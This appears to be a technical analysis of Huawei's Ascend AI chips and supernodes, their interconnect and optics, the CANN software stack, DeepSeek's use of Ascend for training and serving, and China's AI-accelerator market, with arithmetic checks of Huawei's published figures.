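The split suits Huawei because fast memory is its scarcest part. In the CloudMatrix384 production set-up, half the servers did prefill. With the same division, Huawei would need its fast HiZQ memory for only half the chips and could use the cheaper HiBL in the rest. But an operator has to guess how much of each kind of work it will have, and spare 950PRs are a poor substitute for 950DTs if users start asking for longer answers.

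Huawei seems to be taking the idea of a separate prefill chip further with the 960. The two versions of the 950 share one die, but the 960PR does twice as many FP4 operations as the 960DT. Either the two have different dies or Huawei will put more dies into the 960PR. Nvidia, which can buy all the memory it wants, also announced a prefill chip with cheaper memory in 2025, so a shortage of memory isn't the only reason to build one.

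### What Huawei has announced, shown and sold

Xu planned for the Atlas 950 supernode to have 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets, occupying 1,000 square metres. Huawei still gave 8,192 chips as the maximum in March 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Unveils Atlas 950 and TaiShan 950 SuperPoD at MWC Barcelona 2026*. The machine it exhibited in Shanghai in July had 1,024 chips. Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026) lists its specifications as 1 exaFLOPS in FP8, 2 exaFLOPS in FP4 and 256 terabytes of shared memory. Since 1,024 Ascend 950s hold at most 147 terabytes of memory, the rest is presumably attached to CPUs.

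In September Huawei said that Ascend 950 supernodes were in commercial use, but it did not say how many or how large they were. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), an article by China's state news agency, gives the previous generation's maximum as 1,024 chips, so probably no customer has an 8,192-chip machine yet.

News reports disagree about which supernodes Huawei meant when it said it had deployed more than 1,000. Wallstreetcn says they were Ascend 950 machines, and 董 and 白 refer only to the "Ascend series". But *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reproduces nearly all of Wang's speech, in which he gives the figure for 910C supernodes and mentions the 950 separately, with no number. Xu had counted just over 300 of the 910C machines a year earlier. If all 1,000 have the full 384 chips, they contain 384,000 910Cs, about a third of the 1.08 million that SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate for 2025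 and 2026 together.

The next supernode is also smaller than planned. Xu's Atlas 960 was to have 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets by the end of 2027, but the Atlas 960E that Wang announced has 4,096 chips, about a quarter as many. The chip itself is three calendar quarters ahead of schedule.

### UnifiedBus

In an ordinary AI server, the CPU exchanges data with the AI chips over a connection called PCIe. The AI chips communicate with each other over a different link, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and the servers use Ethernet or InfiniBand. Whenever data passes from one type of connection to another, a controller has to repackage it, and often a CPU has to manage the transfer. UnifiedBus (UB) replaces all of these connections with one protocol for processors, memory, storage and switches.

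As in CloudMatrix384, all the memory shares one set of addresses. When a chip needs data, its UB port identifies which machine holds it and sends a request through the switches. That machine's memory controller returns the data without involving a CPU. The program doesn't need to prepare a message for another server, though it still runs faster if the data is nearby.

Huawei's M900 storage system keeps key-value caches on solid-state drives. An AI chip needs five data transfers to reach a shared pool of these drives over PCIe and an ordinary network, but only one over UB, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*. Huawei says that this cuts the wait for the first token by more than half.

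Each Ascend 950 has 72 lanes that carry 112 gigabits per second, grouped into 18 ports:

72 × 112 ÷ 8 = 1,008 gigabytes per second in each direction

Huawei adds the two directions together to get its 2 terabytes per second. The chip can use two of the ports for Ethernet, to connect to other supernodes, which leaves 896 gigabytes per second in each direction for UB. Each Blackwell processor in Nvidia's NVL72 has almost the same bandwidth.

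Huawei began work on UB in 2019, the year the United States put it on the Entity List. Xu says Huawei concentrates on connecting chips because it lacks advanced process nodes. CloudMatrix384 uses version 1.0 of UB. Huawei published the specification of version 2.0 in September 2025 so that other companies could build compatible parts. It has also developed 11 chips of its own for the system, including switches and storage controllers. The specification is of limited use to customers until another company makes the switches. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* questioned how quickly others would adopt even the version of UB that runs over standard Ethernet switches.

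### Moving the optics next to the chip

The plug-in optical modules in CloudMatrix384 sit at the edge of the circuit board. Electrical signals may travel 20 centimetres or more across the board to reach them, fading and distorting on the way, so most modules contain a signal processor to restore the signal. That processor uses much of the module's power.

Near-packaged optics (NPO) converts the signal to light a few centimetres from the chip, so the electrical signal arrives in better condition and needs less repair. Co-packaged optics, which Nvidia uses in some network switches, puts the optical parts inside the chip package. That can save more power, but it makes a faulty optical part much harder to replace.

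Huawei's NPO part, Hi-ONE, carries 7.2 terabits per second, as much as nine 800-gigabit modules. In a press release, Huawei says it is the first NPO engine in mass production and the only one with a built-in light source (newswit, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD*, 2026). Other designs often keep the laser away from the processor because heat shortens the laser's life.

Huawei's figures for the Atlas 960E agree with each other:

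| Huawei's figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 exaFLOPS in FP8 | 4,096 × 2 petaFLOPS | 8.2 exaFLOPS |
| 16 exaFLOPS in FP4 | 4,096 × 4 petaFLOPS | 16.4 exaFLOPS |
| 1 petabyte of memory | 4,096 × 288 GB | 1.18 petabytes |
| 48,000 modules replaced by 5,500 engines | 5,500 × 7.2 ÷ 0.8 | 49,500 modules |
| 550 kW saved | 550 kW ÷ 48,000 | 11.5 W per module |

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives 40,000 modules, which fits the engines' capacity less well.

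The power saving of 550 kilowatts, about as much as an entire CloudMatrix384 uses, is plausible but hard to check because Huawei's announcement gives no figure for the engine's own consumption. An 800-gigabit module typically draws about 15 watts, so 48,000 of them would use 720 kilowatts. Subtracting the saving leaves 170 kilowatts for the engines, or 31 watts each, which would mean that Hi-ONE uses less than a quarter as much energy per bit as the modules.

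The machine's 5,500 engines also suggest that not all of its links are optical. At 1.1 terabytes per second in each direction, 4,096 chips need about 5,000 engines to send and receive all their traffic as light, and the other ends of the links need about 5,000 more. With 5,500 engines, only a little over half of the traffic could be optical. Huawei says it combines short copper links with long optical ones.

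### Failures, repair and cooling

If 1% of the optical parts failed each year, an operator with 48,000 modules would have to replace more than one a day. With 5,500 engines, the operator would replace about one a week. But each engine carries nine times as much traffic as a module, and a technician can't pull it out of the front panel.

UB therefore has to keep running when a link fails. Xu says it detects a fault on an optical path and switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, without affecting the software. He also says Huawei made its optical links 100 times more reliable, but doesn't give the baseline failure rate.

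For the Atlas 960E, Huawei claims twice the running time between faults and an availability of 99.8%, which allows 17.5 hours of downtime a year per supernode. A cluster of about 100,000 chips needs 25 of these supernodes, and if they failed independently, all 25 would be working 95% of the time. Training jobs usually save their progress at intervals, so after a fault the operator also loses whatever the cluster has computed since the last save.

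Optical links make cooling easier because the chips don't have to be close together. Nvidia packs 72 processors into one rack to keep them close enough together for copper links, and needs liquid to cool them. Huawei can spread its chips over more cabinets and plans an air-cooled version of the 960 supernode as well as a liquid-cooled one. 李 gives their dates as the second and third quarters of 2027, while Wallstreetcn gives the third and fourth.

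### Why large clusters waste time

In training, each chip processes part of the data and then has to exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. While it waits, its arithmetic units are idle. Model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) measures how much of the cluster's capacity does useful work:

MFU = useful operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second)

Suppose each Ascend 950 has to exchange 10 gigabytes, spread evenly over 1,023 other chips, in every step. In a server with eight chips, each chip can reach only seven of the others over the fast network. The rest of the data goes over the two Ethernet ports, which together carry 100 gigabytes per second, and takes about 99 milliseconds. If all 1,024 chips are in one supernode, the exchange takes 11 milliseconds. Software can hide some of this delay by computing and communicating at the same time.

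According to Wang, communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of ordinary servers. Huawei gave two different figures for the benefit of its supernodes. Wang said that in a simulation by a Huawei laboratory, a cluster of 4,096-chip supernodes had 2.75 times the MFU of a cluster of eight-chip servers. On the same day, Yang Chaobin, who runs Huawei's network and computing business, said that UB raised the MFU of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, a factor of 1.75. 李 doesn't say whether Yang's figures were measured.

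Eliminating communication time can't easily explain the larger gain. If communication took 40% of the time and Huawei eliminated all of it, MFU would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67. A factor of 1.75 requires cutting total time by 43%, and 2.75 requires cutting it by 64%. Starting from Yang's 20%, Wang's factor of 2.75 would give an MFU of 55%. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Wang may have assumed a lower starting point, or a model that needs unusually much communication.

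Huawei was still testing the 960 system in September, so neither number can have been measured on it. Yang's claim is more believable, and it would be valuable if true. Raising the efficiency of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35% is equivalent to adding 75,000 chips at the old efficiency.

### A million processors

Huawei calls the overall design Peerium. Its press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), says the design lets a million processors work as one computer and "breaks through the Turing paradigm". The technical idea is more modest, a nested form of bulk synchronous parallel computing. In that method, which dates from 1990, all processors compute, exchange results and wait for the slowest before they continue. Nesting presumably means that small groups synchronise often and the whole machine only occasionally.

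A network with two tiers of switches joins several supernodes into a cluster. If each switch has *n* ports, the network can connect *n*² ÷ 2 chips at full speed. 李 gives a maximum of 32,000 chips for one such network, about what 256-port switches would allow (256² ÷ 2 = 32,768). To connect more chips, Huawei splits each chip's connection into four thinner ones and attaches each to a separate network. If each port is also split in four, a switch has 1,024 ports and the limit rises to 1,024² ÷ 2 = 524,288, close to the 512,000 that Huawei states. For a million chips, Huawei adds a layout it calls multi-rail. In such layouts, each chip usually connects directly only to its counterparts in other supernodes and reaches the remaining chips through its own supernode.

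The largest cluster Huawei says it is building has 256,000 Ascend 950s. The September press release said Huawei was deploying it, and a later summary on LiveNews.co.nz said Huawei was also testing it. Neither gives the number of chips running. The cluster would take about a quarter of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It is about half the size of the 524,288-chip cluster that Xu had promised for the end of the year.

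A million-chip cluster looks far off. Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E for only 800,000 accelerators in 2027, across all its chip designers. The cluster would draw 1.5 gigawatts at CloudMatrix384's 1.5 kilowatts per chip. It would also need 244 supernodes. If each were available 99.8% of the time, all of them would be working at once only 61% of the time, so the software would have to continue training with some of them missing.

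### Compared with Nvidia's machines

Xu compared the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with the NVL144, which Nvidia planned for late 2026. By his count, Huawei's machine has 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. But he counted each Nvidia die as a chip, while counting each pair of Huawei dies as one chip. The NVL144 has 72 processors with two dies each, so the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many processors.

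The comparison looks very different for the machines Huawei has shown or scheduled. The figures for Nvidia's two newer systems come from its March 2025 plans.

| | Processors | FP8 exaFLOPS | FP4 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 |
| Nvidia NVL144, planned for 2026 | 72 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Atlas 960E, planned for 2027 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
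| Nvidia NVL576, planned for 2027 | 144 | 5 | 15 |

The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited does slightly less FP8 arithmetic than a single NVL144 rack. The Atlas 960E should be only 9% faster than the NVL576 in FP4, with 28 times as many processors. Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei's advantage is the number of chips it can put on one fast network, which matters most for jobs too large for one Nvidia rack. For those jobs, Nvidia's customers connect racks over slower links, and they still build very large clusters. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's planned cluster with one that Oracle offers. Huawei's would have 524,288 chips and reach 1 zettaFLOPS (1,000 exaFLOPS) in FP4, while Oracle's has 131,072 Nvidia B200s and is listed at 2.4 zettaFLOPS. Oracle's figure works out to 18 petaFLOPS per chip, which the B200 reaches only if it can skip half of the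 numbers because they are zero. Without that shortcut, Oracle's cluster does about 1.2 zettaFLOPS, still more than Huawei's, with a quarter as many chips.

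## CANN, DeepSeek and the software for Ascend chips

Huawei's supernodes get near their advertised speed only if software keeps the chips busy. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute first used an open-source recipe to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. Model FLOPS utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes into training the model, was 11.67%. The team reports in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) that better software raised this to 34.22%, nearly tripling training speed without adding chips.

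### From PyTorch to the chip

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework, and never program the chip directly. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes the layers in between on an Ascend system:

1. PyTorch breaks the model into operators, such as matrix multiplication or softmax, which turns a row of scores into weights that add up to one.
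2. A plug-in called torch_npu finds a kernel for each operator in the library of CANN, Huawei's software layer. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip itself.
3. CANN's graph compiler can plan a long sequence of operators in advance, so that the host CPU doesn't have to launch each one separately.
4. HCCL, CANN's communication library, exchanges data between chips.
5. CANN's runtime queues the kernels, and the driver passes them to the chip.

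Companies that serve a model to users add an inference engine such as vLLM, which groups requests into batches and manages the key-value cache. The Ascend version, vLLM-Ascend, is a separate plug-in that replaces large parts of vLLM.

Every layer of CANN has a counterpart in Nvidia's CUDA, so a model that uses only standard PyTorch operators can move to Ascend with few changes. But the fastest models rely on custom CUDA kernels written for Nvidia's chips, which engineers have to rewrite for Ascend.

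### The chip as a programmer sees it

Each of the 910C's two dies has 24 cube cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 vector cores, which do simpler calculations such as sums and exponentials, according to *AMLA* (2025). Scalar units in every core handle loops and memory addresses. Transfer engines copy data between the chip's HBM and the cores' own small buffers. A vector core's buffer holds 192 kilobytes.

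A CUDA program describes what a single thread does, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. While some threads wait for data, others compute, so the programmer can leave much of the scheduling to the hardware. The Ascend 910B has a small number of powerful cores and can't hide delays this way, as *Towards Efficient Multi-Scale Deformable Attention on NPU* (2025) explains. Its programmers write in Ascend C, a form of C++, and have to schedule data transfers so that the next block arrives while a core works on the current one. A CUDA kernel contains no such schedule, so a line-by-line translation would leave the cores waiting for data.

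The Ascend 950 is closer to a GPU. It supports GPU-style threads as well as vector instructions, according to the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). It also has a separate engine for communication, a job that took up vector cores in CloudMatrix384. But the 950 has a new instruction set, according to *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* (Tom's Hardware), so engineers probably have to retune the kernels they wrote for the 910C.

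### Moving attention to Ascend

Attention shows what a port involves. FlashAttention, the standard method on Nvidia's chips, works through the text in blocks:

1. Matrix units multiply a block of queries by a block of keys to get scores.
2. Vector units turn the scores into weights and keep track of the largest score so far.
3. Matrix units multiply the weights by a block of values.
4. Vector units add the result to a running total. If a larger score has turned up, they first rescale the old total.

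Attention alternates between matrix and vector units. In an Nvidia GPU, these units share fast memory inside each core, so the attention scores stay there. In the 910C, the cube (matrix) and vector cores have separate memories and exchange data through the chip's shared cache or HBM. *FastAttention* (2024), which describes a port of FlashAttention to Ascend, therefore recommends a pipeline in which the cube cores start on the next block of scores while the vector cores are still processing the previous one.

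The block size has to change too, because blocks sized for a GPU leave part of Ascend's larger buffers empty. A block of 128 queries and 256 keys gives 32,768 attention scores, which at 32 bits each exactly fill a cube core's 128-kilobyte output buffer.

*AMLA* removes some of the traffic in step 4 by replacing the multiplications with additions. A computer stores a floating-point number as a fraction and a power of two, so adding 3 to the exponent multiplies the number by 8. The chip can do these additions while it writes to memory, without sending the old total back through the vector cores.

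This work must be redone when a model changes its attention mechanism. DeepSeek-V4 selects only some of the earlier tokens, which reduces arithmetic but scatters the data across memory. In the Shenzhen team's measurements, ordinary matrix multiplications kept the cube cores more than 90% busy. The sparse-attention kernels used the vector units' arithmetic only about 9.5% of the time and spent the rest mostly on moving data and calculating addresses. These kernels took about a quarter of all computing time, more than the model's main matrix multiplications combined.

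### Opening CANN to outsiders

Huawei can't write every kernel itself. It began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 and now supports languages, including Triton and TileLang, in which one kernel can run on several kinds of chip. The programmer describes operations on blocks of data, and a compiler works out most of the details for a particular chip.

TileLang matters to Ascend mainly because DeepSeek uses it. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote most of the model's specialised kernels in TileLang. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and five of its own libraries, including those for matrix multiplication and communication between experts. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the relationship as a trade, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips on and DeepSeek can't buy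 the computing power it needs elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2027 or 2028.

At Huawei's conference in September 2026, David Wang said CANN had more than 5,200 monthly active developers, 61% of them outside Huawei. Over 90 open-source projects support Ascend, and PyTorch's website now offers a version for Ascend, the first for a Chinese chip. According to 杨's transcript, Wang also said developers had trained more than 40 models "natively" on Ascend.

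If the 61% refers to the monthly figure, about 3,200 outsiders work on CANN in a given month. That is real growth for a project that opened a year earlier, but the community is small next to CUDA's, which has millions of registered developers by Nvidia's count. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many people use CANN without contributing to it. Wang didn't say how large the 40 models were or whether their developers also used Nvidia chips.

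### Imitating CUDA instead

Chinese rivals such as Moore Threads and MetaX model their programming interfaces on CUDA, which makes switching easier at first because customers can recompile much of their existing code. But these companies have to follow every change Nvidia makes, and Nvidia's licence terms forbid developers from translating the output of its CUDA tools for other chips.

A familiar interface also doesn't make the code fast. AMD's ROCm closely resembles CUDA, yet when DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, AMD's MI355X could generate only one or two tokens per second per user. AMD's engineers then raised throughput more than a hundredfold in about a month, according to Shan and colleagues, mostly by replacing generic PyTorch code with kernels written for the chip.

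Shan and colleagues count CANN and CUDA as the only two software stacks that worked well with DeepSeek V4 on release day. They based their assessment of Huawei on its documentation and a recorded profile, and had not yet published a direct comparison with Nvidia. TrendForce reports that Cambricon also supported V4 that day through vLLM. Huawei's advantage probably came more from early access to the model than from its choice of interface.

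### Training on Ascend

Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is harder than serving because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak compute used for the model's calculations, was 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips.

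The larger cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of almost the same size, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. Each H800 therefore processed tokens about six times as fast as each Ascend, even though the Ascends' MFU was respectable. Part of the difference is that DeepSeek trained in FP8, which Ascend chips didn't support at the time.

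In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run because of unstable chips, slow links and immature software. It then went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. Neither company confirmed the account.

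It is still unclear how much of V4's training took place on Ascend. Huawei said its chips had contributed but didn't say at which stage. *DeepSeek-V4* reports tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips of its method for exchanging data between experts, but gives speed-ups only for inference and similar work. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

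The best evidence for pre-training without Nvidia comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to return to an earlier saved state. Meituan didn't name the chips but said they had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes, so Cunningham infers that they were 64-gigabyte 910Bs or something similar.

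The claim is plausible. Training usually takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 48 billion active parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens requires about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham estimates that the cluster could have done the training in about 33 days, assuming the same 30% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) as Huawei's Pangu run. But Meituan hasn't published the actual duration, MFU or failure rate. The model also performs below the leading ones.

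Other teams, including the Shenzhen team that worked on V4-Pro, have used Ascend chips for post-training, which refines a pre-trained model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) probably describes the same project and, citing the Shenzhen government, reports a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. In the team's profiling, communication took up 52% of the chips' time. Sending tokens to experts accounted for only 8%, because the supernode's links are fast. Most of the remaining communication time went into combining partial results and passing data from one group of layers to the next.

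DeepSeek may try pre-training on Ascend again. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported in November 2026 that the company plans to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to use the Ascend 950 in 2027. DeepSeek hasn't announced such a plan.

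### DeepSeek's UE8M0 format

A week after the Financial Times report, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said that its number format, UE8M0, was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. The format stores the scaling factors that go with the model's numbers, not the numbers themselves.

The usual FP8 format can't represent anything above 448, so software divides each block of numbers by a common factor and stores the factor separately. UE8M0 is unsigned and has eight exponent bits and no fraction bits, so the factor can only be a power of two:

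factor = 2^(stored number − 127)

If the largest number in a block is 1,000, the ideal factor is 1,000 ÷ 448 = 2.23, but UE8M0 has to round this up to 4, stored as 129. Dividing 1,000 by 4 gives 250, which FP8 rounds to 256. Multiplying by 4 again gives 1,024, an error of 2.4%. However, the factor takes one byte instead of the four DeepSeek used before, and the chip can apply it by changing an exponent, as in the attention example.

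The Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Blackwell both support FP8 with such factors, which are part of an industry standard that Nvidia helped to write. DeepSeek's choice made its models ready for new Chinese chips without making them less suitable for Nvidia's.

### Serving on Ascend

Ascend's record in serving models is much stronger. Its chips have handled part of the traffic for DeepSeek's paid service since V4's release. Supply was the first limit. According to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, DeepSeek warned in April that V4's throughput would stay limited until Ascend 950PR supernodes shipped in quantity in the second half of the year.

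In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, on both Ascend and Blackwell. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of real traffic on Ascend 950s. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

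The wait is short largely because DeepSeek had already processed and cached most of the prompt tokens in earlier requests. The original V4-Flash uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so a single Ascend 950 running at its full FP8 speed would need about 2.5 seconds to process a new prompt of 98,000 tokens. The generation speed is more impressive, but DeepSeek didn't say how many chips it used or how many users each chip served, so the figures don't show the cost.

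Users without DeepSeek's engineers have had more trouble. Yu set up V4-Flash on a single 16-device Ascend 910 system, once to grade other models' answers and once with an added vision component. Getting both to work took twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have sped up the system, because they caused crashes or wrong results. One fault corrupted the model's output without any error message, and under sustained load the chips sometimes reported hardware-level errors that stopped the service.

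Both systems eventually worked, and the vision model matched its reference scores. Yu's experience comes from one machine, and many of the patches concerned an unusual combination of images, sparse attention and a model split into successive stages. For the ordinary text version, vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* provides a ready-made script that runs on one Ascend server. Ascend's software seems to work well in configurations that Huawei and its partners have tested, but unreliably in others.

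### Do models designed for Chinese chips make up for weaker hardware?

Chinese developers increasingly fit their models to the chips they can get. Huawei simulated about 10,000 possible designs for Pangu Ultra MoE before training it. The chosen design had 61 layers and trained almost 15% faster than an otherwise identical model with 66, with about half of that gain coming from having fewer layers. It closely resembles DeepSeek-V3, which also has 61 layers and 256 experts. DeepSeek designed that model for Nvidia's H800, so a design that works well on Ascend apparently works well on Nvidia chips too.

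Sparse experts need a lot of communication between chips, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives a rule for when a chip can hide it behind its computing. For V4-Pro:

peak arithmetic ÷ link bandwidth ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

With the 8-bit speeds and one-way link speeds of each system, this gives:

| Chip and network | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT in a supernode | 1,150 |
| Ascend 910C in a supernode | 3,840 |
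| Nvidia B300 in an NVL72 rack | 5,600 |
| Ascend 910C over the scale-out network | 30,100 |

All three chips pass within their fast networks, and the Ascends pass more easily because they compute more slowly. Between supernodes, the 910C fails by a wide margin. Models with sparse experts are therefore well suited to both Huawei's supernodes and Nvidia's racks, but the 950DT's spare link capacity doesn't make it compute faster.

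Compressing the attention memory saves even more. V4 merges the stored entries for every 4 tokens into one in some layers, and for every 128 tokens in others. DeepSeek says that with a context of a million tokens, V4's key-value cache is about 2% the size of a common older design's. In a model with 60 layers, the older cache would take up 246 gigabytes, more than a 950DT can hold, while V4's would take up about 5 gigabytes. The improvement over DeepSeek-V3 is smaller, from about 70 gigabytes to about 5, because V3 already compressed its cache.

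Huawei's 950DT can read 5 gigabytes in 1.2 milliseconds, and Nvidia's B300 can do it in 0.6. Compression speeds up both chips by the same factor, so Nvidia's remains twice as fast. Compression helps Huawei more only where memory capacity determines whether a job fits. It also helps old chips from other companies. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports 1,327 tokens per second for 64 simultaneous requests on four AMD MI250 accelerators from 2021.

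Nvidia benefits slightly from low-precision number formats. V4 stores most of its experts' weights in FP4, which takes half the memory of an 8-bit format. The 910C has to run V4-Flash in 8-bit integers, the format it also used for DeepSeek-R1, and the model takes up about 300 gigabytes. The 950 supports FP4, but the B300 is almost seven times as fast at FP4 arithmetic, compared with about five times at FP8.

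These designs let Chinese companies do more with the chips they have but do little to close the gap with competitors that use the same designs on better chips. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 serves models about three times as fast as a 950DT and trains them eight to ten times as fast.

### Kernels written by AI

Coding agents could make it much cheaper to leave CUDA, because they can write and test the thousands of kernels that Huawei's customers need. But in January 2026, *AscendCraft* (Ge, 2026) reported that language models asked to write Ascend C directly almost never produced correct kernels. *AgenticCANN* (2026) attributes this to a lack of examples, since the internet has plenty of CUDA code but hardly any Ascend C. Ge got better results by having the models write in a simpler language first and then convert the code to Ascend C step by step. Of the kernels this produced,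 46.2% ran at least as fast as PyTorch's standard ones.

By October the results were far better. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) describes a group of agents that wrote 53 operators for the Ascend 950PR. Their kernels passed all 1,060 standard tests and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones. The average score was 79 out of 100, with half the points for speed. On the hardest operators, the hidden-test score fell to 63. The results are somewhat inflated because the leaderboard takes the best attempt for each operator.

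Fifteen of the 53 operators still failed at least one hidden test. A kernel that gives wrong results only for unusual inputs can spoil a training run without crashing it, so engineers have to check the code, though that takes less time than writing it.

Agents also tune kernels in real training systems. As part of the work that raised its MFU to 34.22%, the Shenzhen team used AuraKernel, an agent that combines a language model with a mathematical solver that picks block sizes. *ForgeTrain* (2026) has AI develop whole training programs, including two for Ascend, but the models they train have only 130 million and 1 billion parameters.

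Coding agents reduce the advantage Nvidia has from nearly two decades of CUDA code. They don't favour Huawei in particular, since they can also write kernels for AMD's and Nvidia's chips. Each kernel that Huawei or DeepSeek publishes also gives the next generation of coding models more Ascend C to learn from.

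## Other Chinese chip designers and the competition for factory capacity

Huawei supplies about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sell. The rest come from smaller designers, most of which need wafers from SMIC, the foundry Huawei also uses. The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia supplied 55% of them, Chinese companies 41% and AMD 4%. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

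| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | about 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | about 100,000 (5%) |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | about 80,000 (4%) |
| Hygon | about 80,000 (2%) | about 60,000 (3%) |

The half-year figures for the last four companies are calculated from their rounded shares of a market of about 2 million cards. That market was no larger than in an average half of 2025, so Chinese suppliers grew mainly by replacing Nvidia, whose shipments fell 44% from a year earlier. Chinese suppliers together had at most 66% of the market, or about 62% if AMD's share stayed at 4%.

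At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship 1.14 million cards in 2026. That is consistent with DIGITIMES's forecast that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators this year, more than half of them made by Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends, which would mean that Huawei either ships many more cards in the second half than in the first or still has many chips in stock at the end of the year.

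### Why card counts mislead

IDC counts every card as one, although Nvidia's H200 does 6.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as its H20. IDC didn't specify which products make up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they include Blackwell chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The answer changes the comparison with Huawei completely:

| Shipments in the first half of 2026 | 16-bit exaFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, million TB/s |
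|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, if every card was an H20 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia, if every card was an H200 | 671 | 3.3 |
| Huawei, if every card was a 910C | 430 | 1.8 |

Huawei delivered either four times as much arithmetic capacity as Nvidia or a third less, depending on which Nvidia models are assumed, and less memory bandwidth in both cases. Nvidia's actual figure could be lower than either estimate, because few H20s reportedly went to China, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s there by late 2026, and many of its 678,000 cards may be weaker models that need no licence.

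The Chinese total also covers a mix of chips. DIGITIMES' forecast is 136% above its 2025 figure, which implies about 900,000 for that year, whereas IDC counted 1.65 million. The two figures are consistent if nearly half of the Chinese cards sold in 2025 fell short of DIGITIMES' definition of high-end. Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia does worldwide, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips provide less than 4% as much computing power.

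### The designers and their chips

| Designer | Manufacturing | Software | Recent chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | SMIC N+2 | Neuware, its own | Siyuan 590, with HBM |
| Kunlunxin | moving from Samsung to SMIC | its own, with PyTorch support | M100, for inference |
| T-Head | SMIC N+2 | SAIL, its own, with PyTorch support | Zhenwu M890, 144 GB of HBM3 |
| Moore Threads | SMIC N+2 | MUSA, modelled on CUDA | MTT S5000, 80 GB |
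| MetaX | a Chinese process | MACA, modelled on CUDA | C600, 144 GB of HBM3E |
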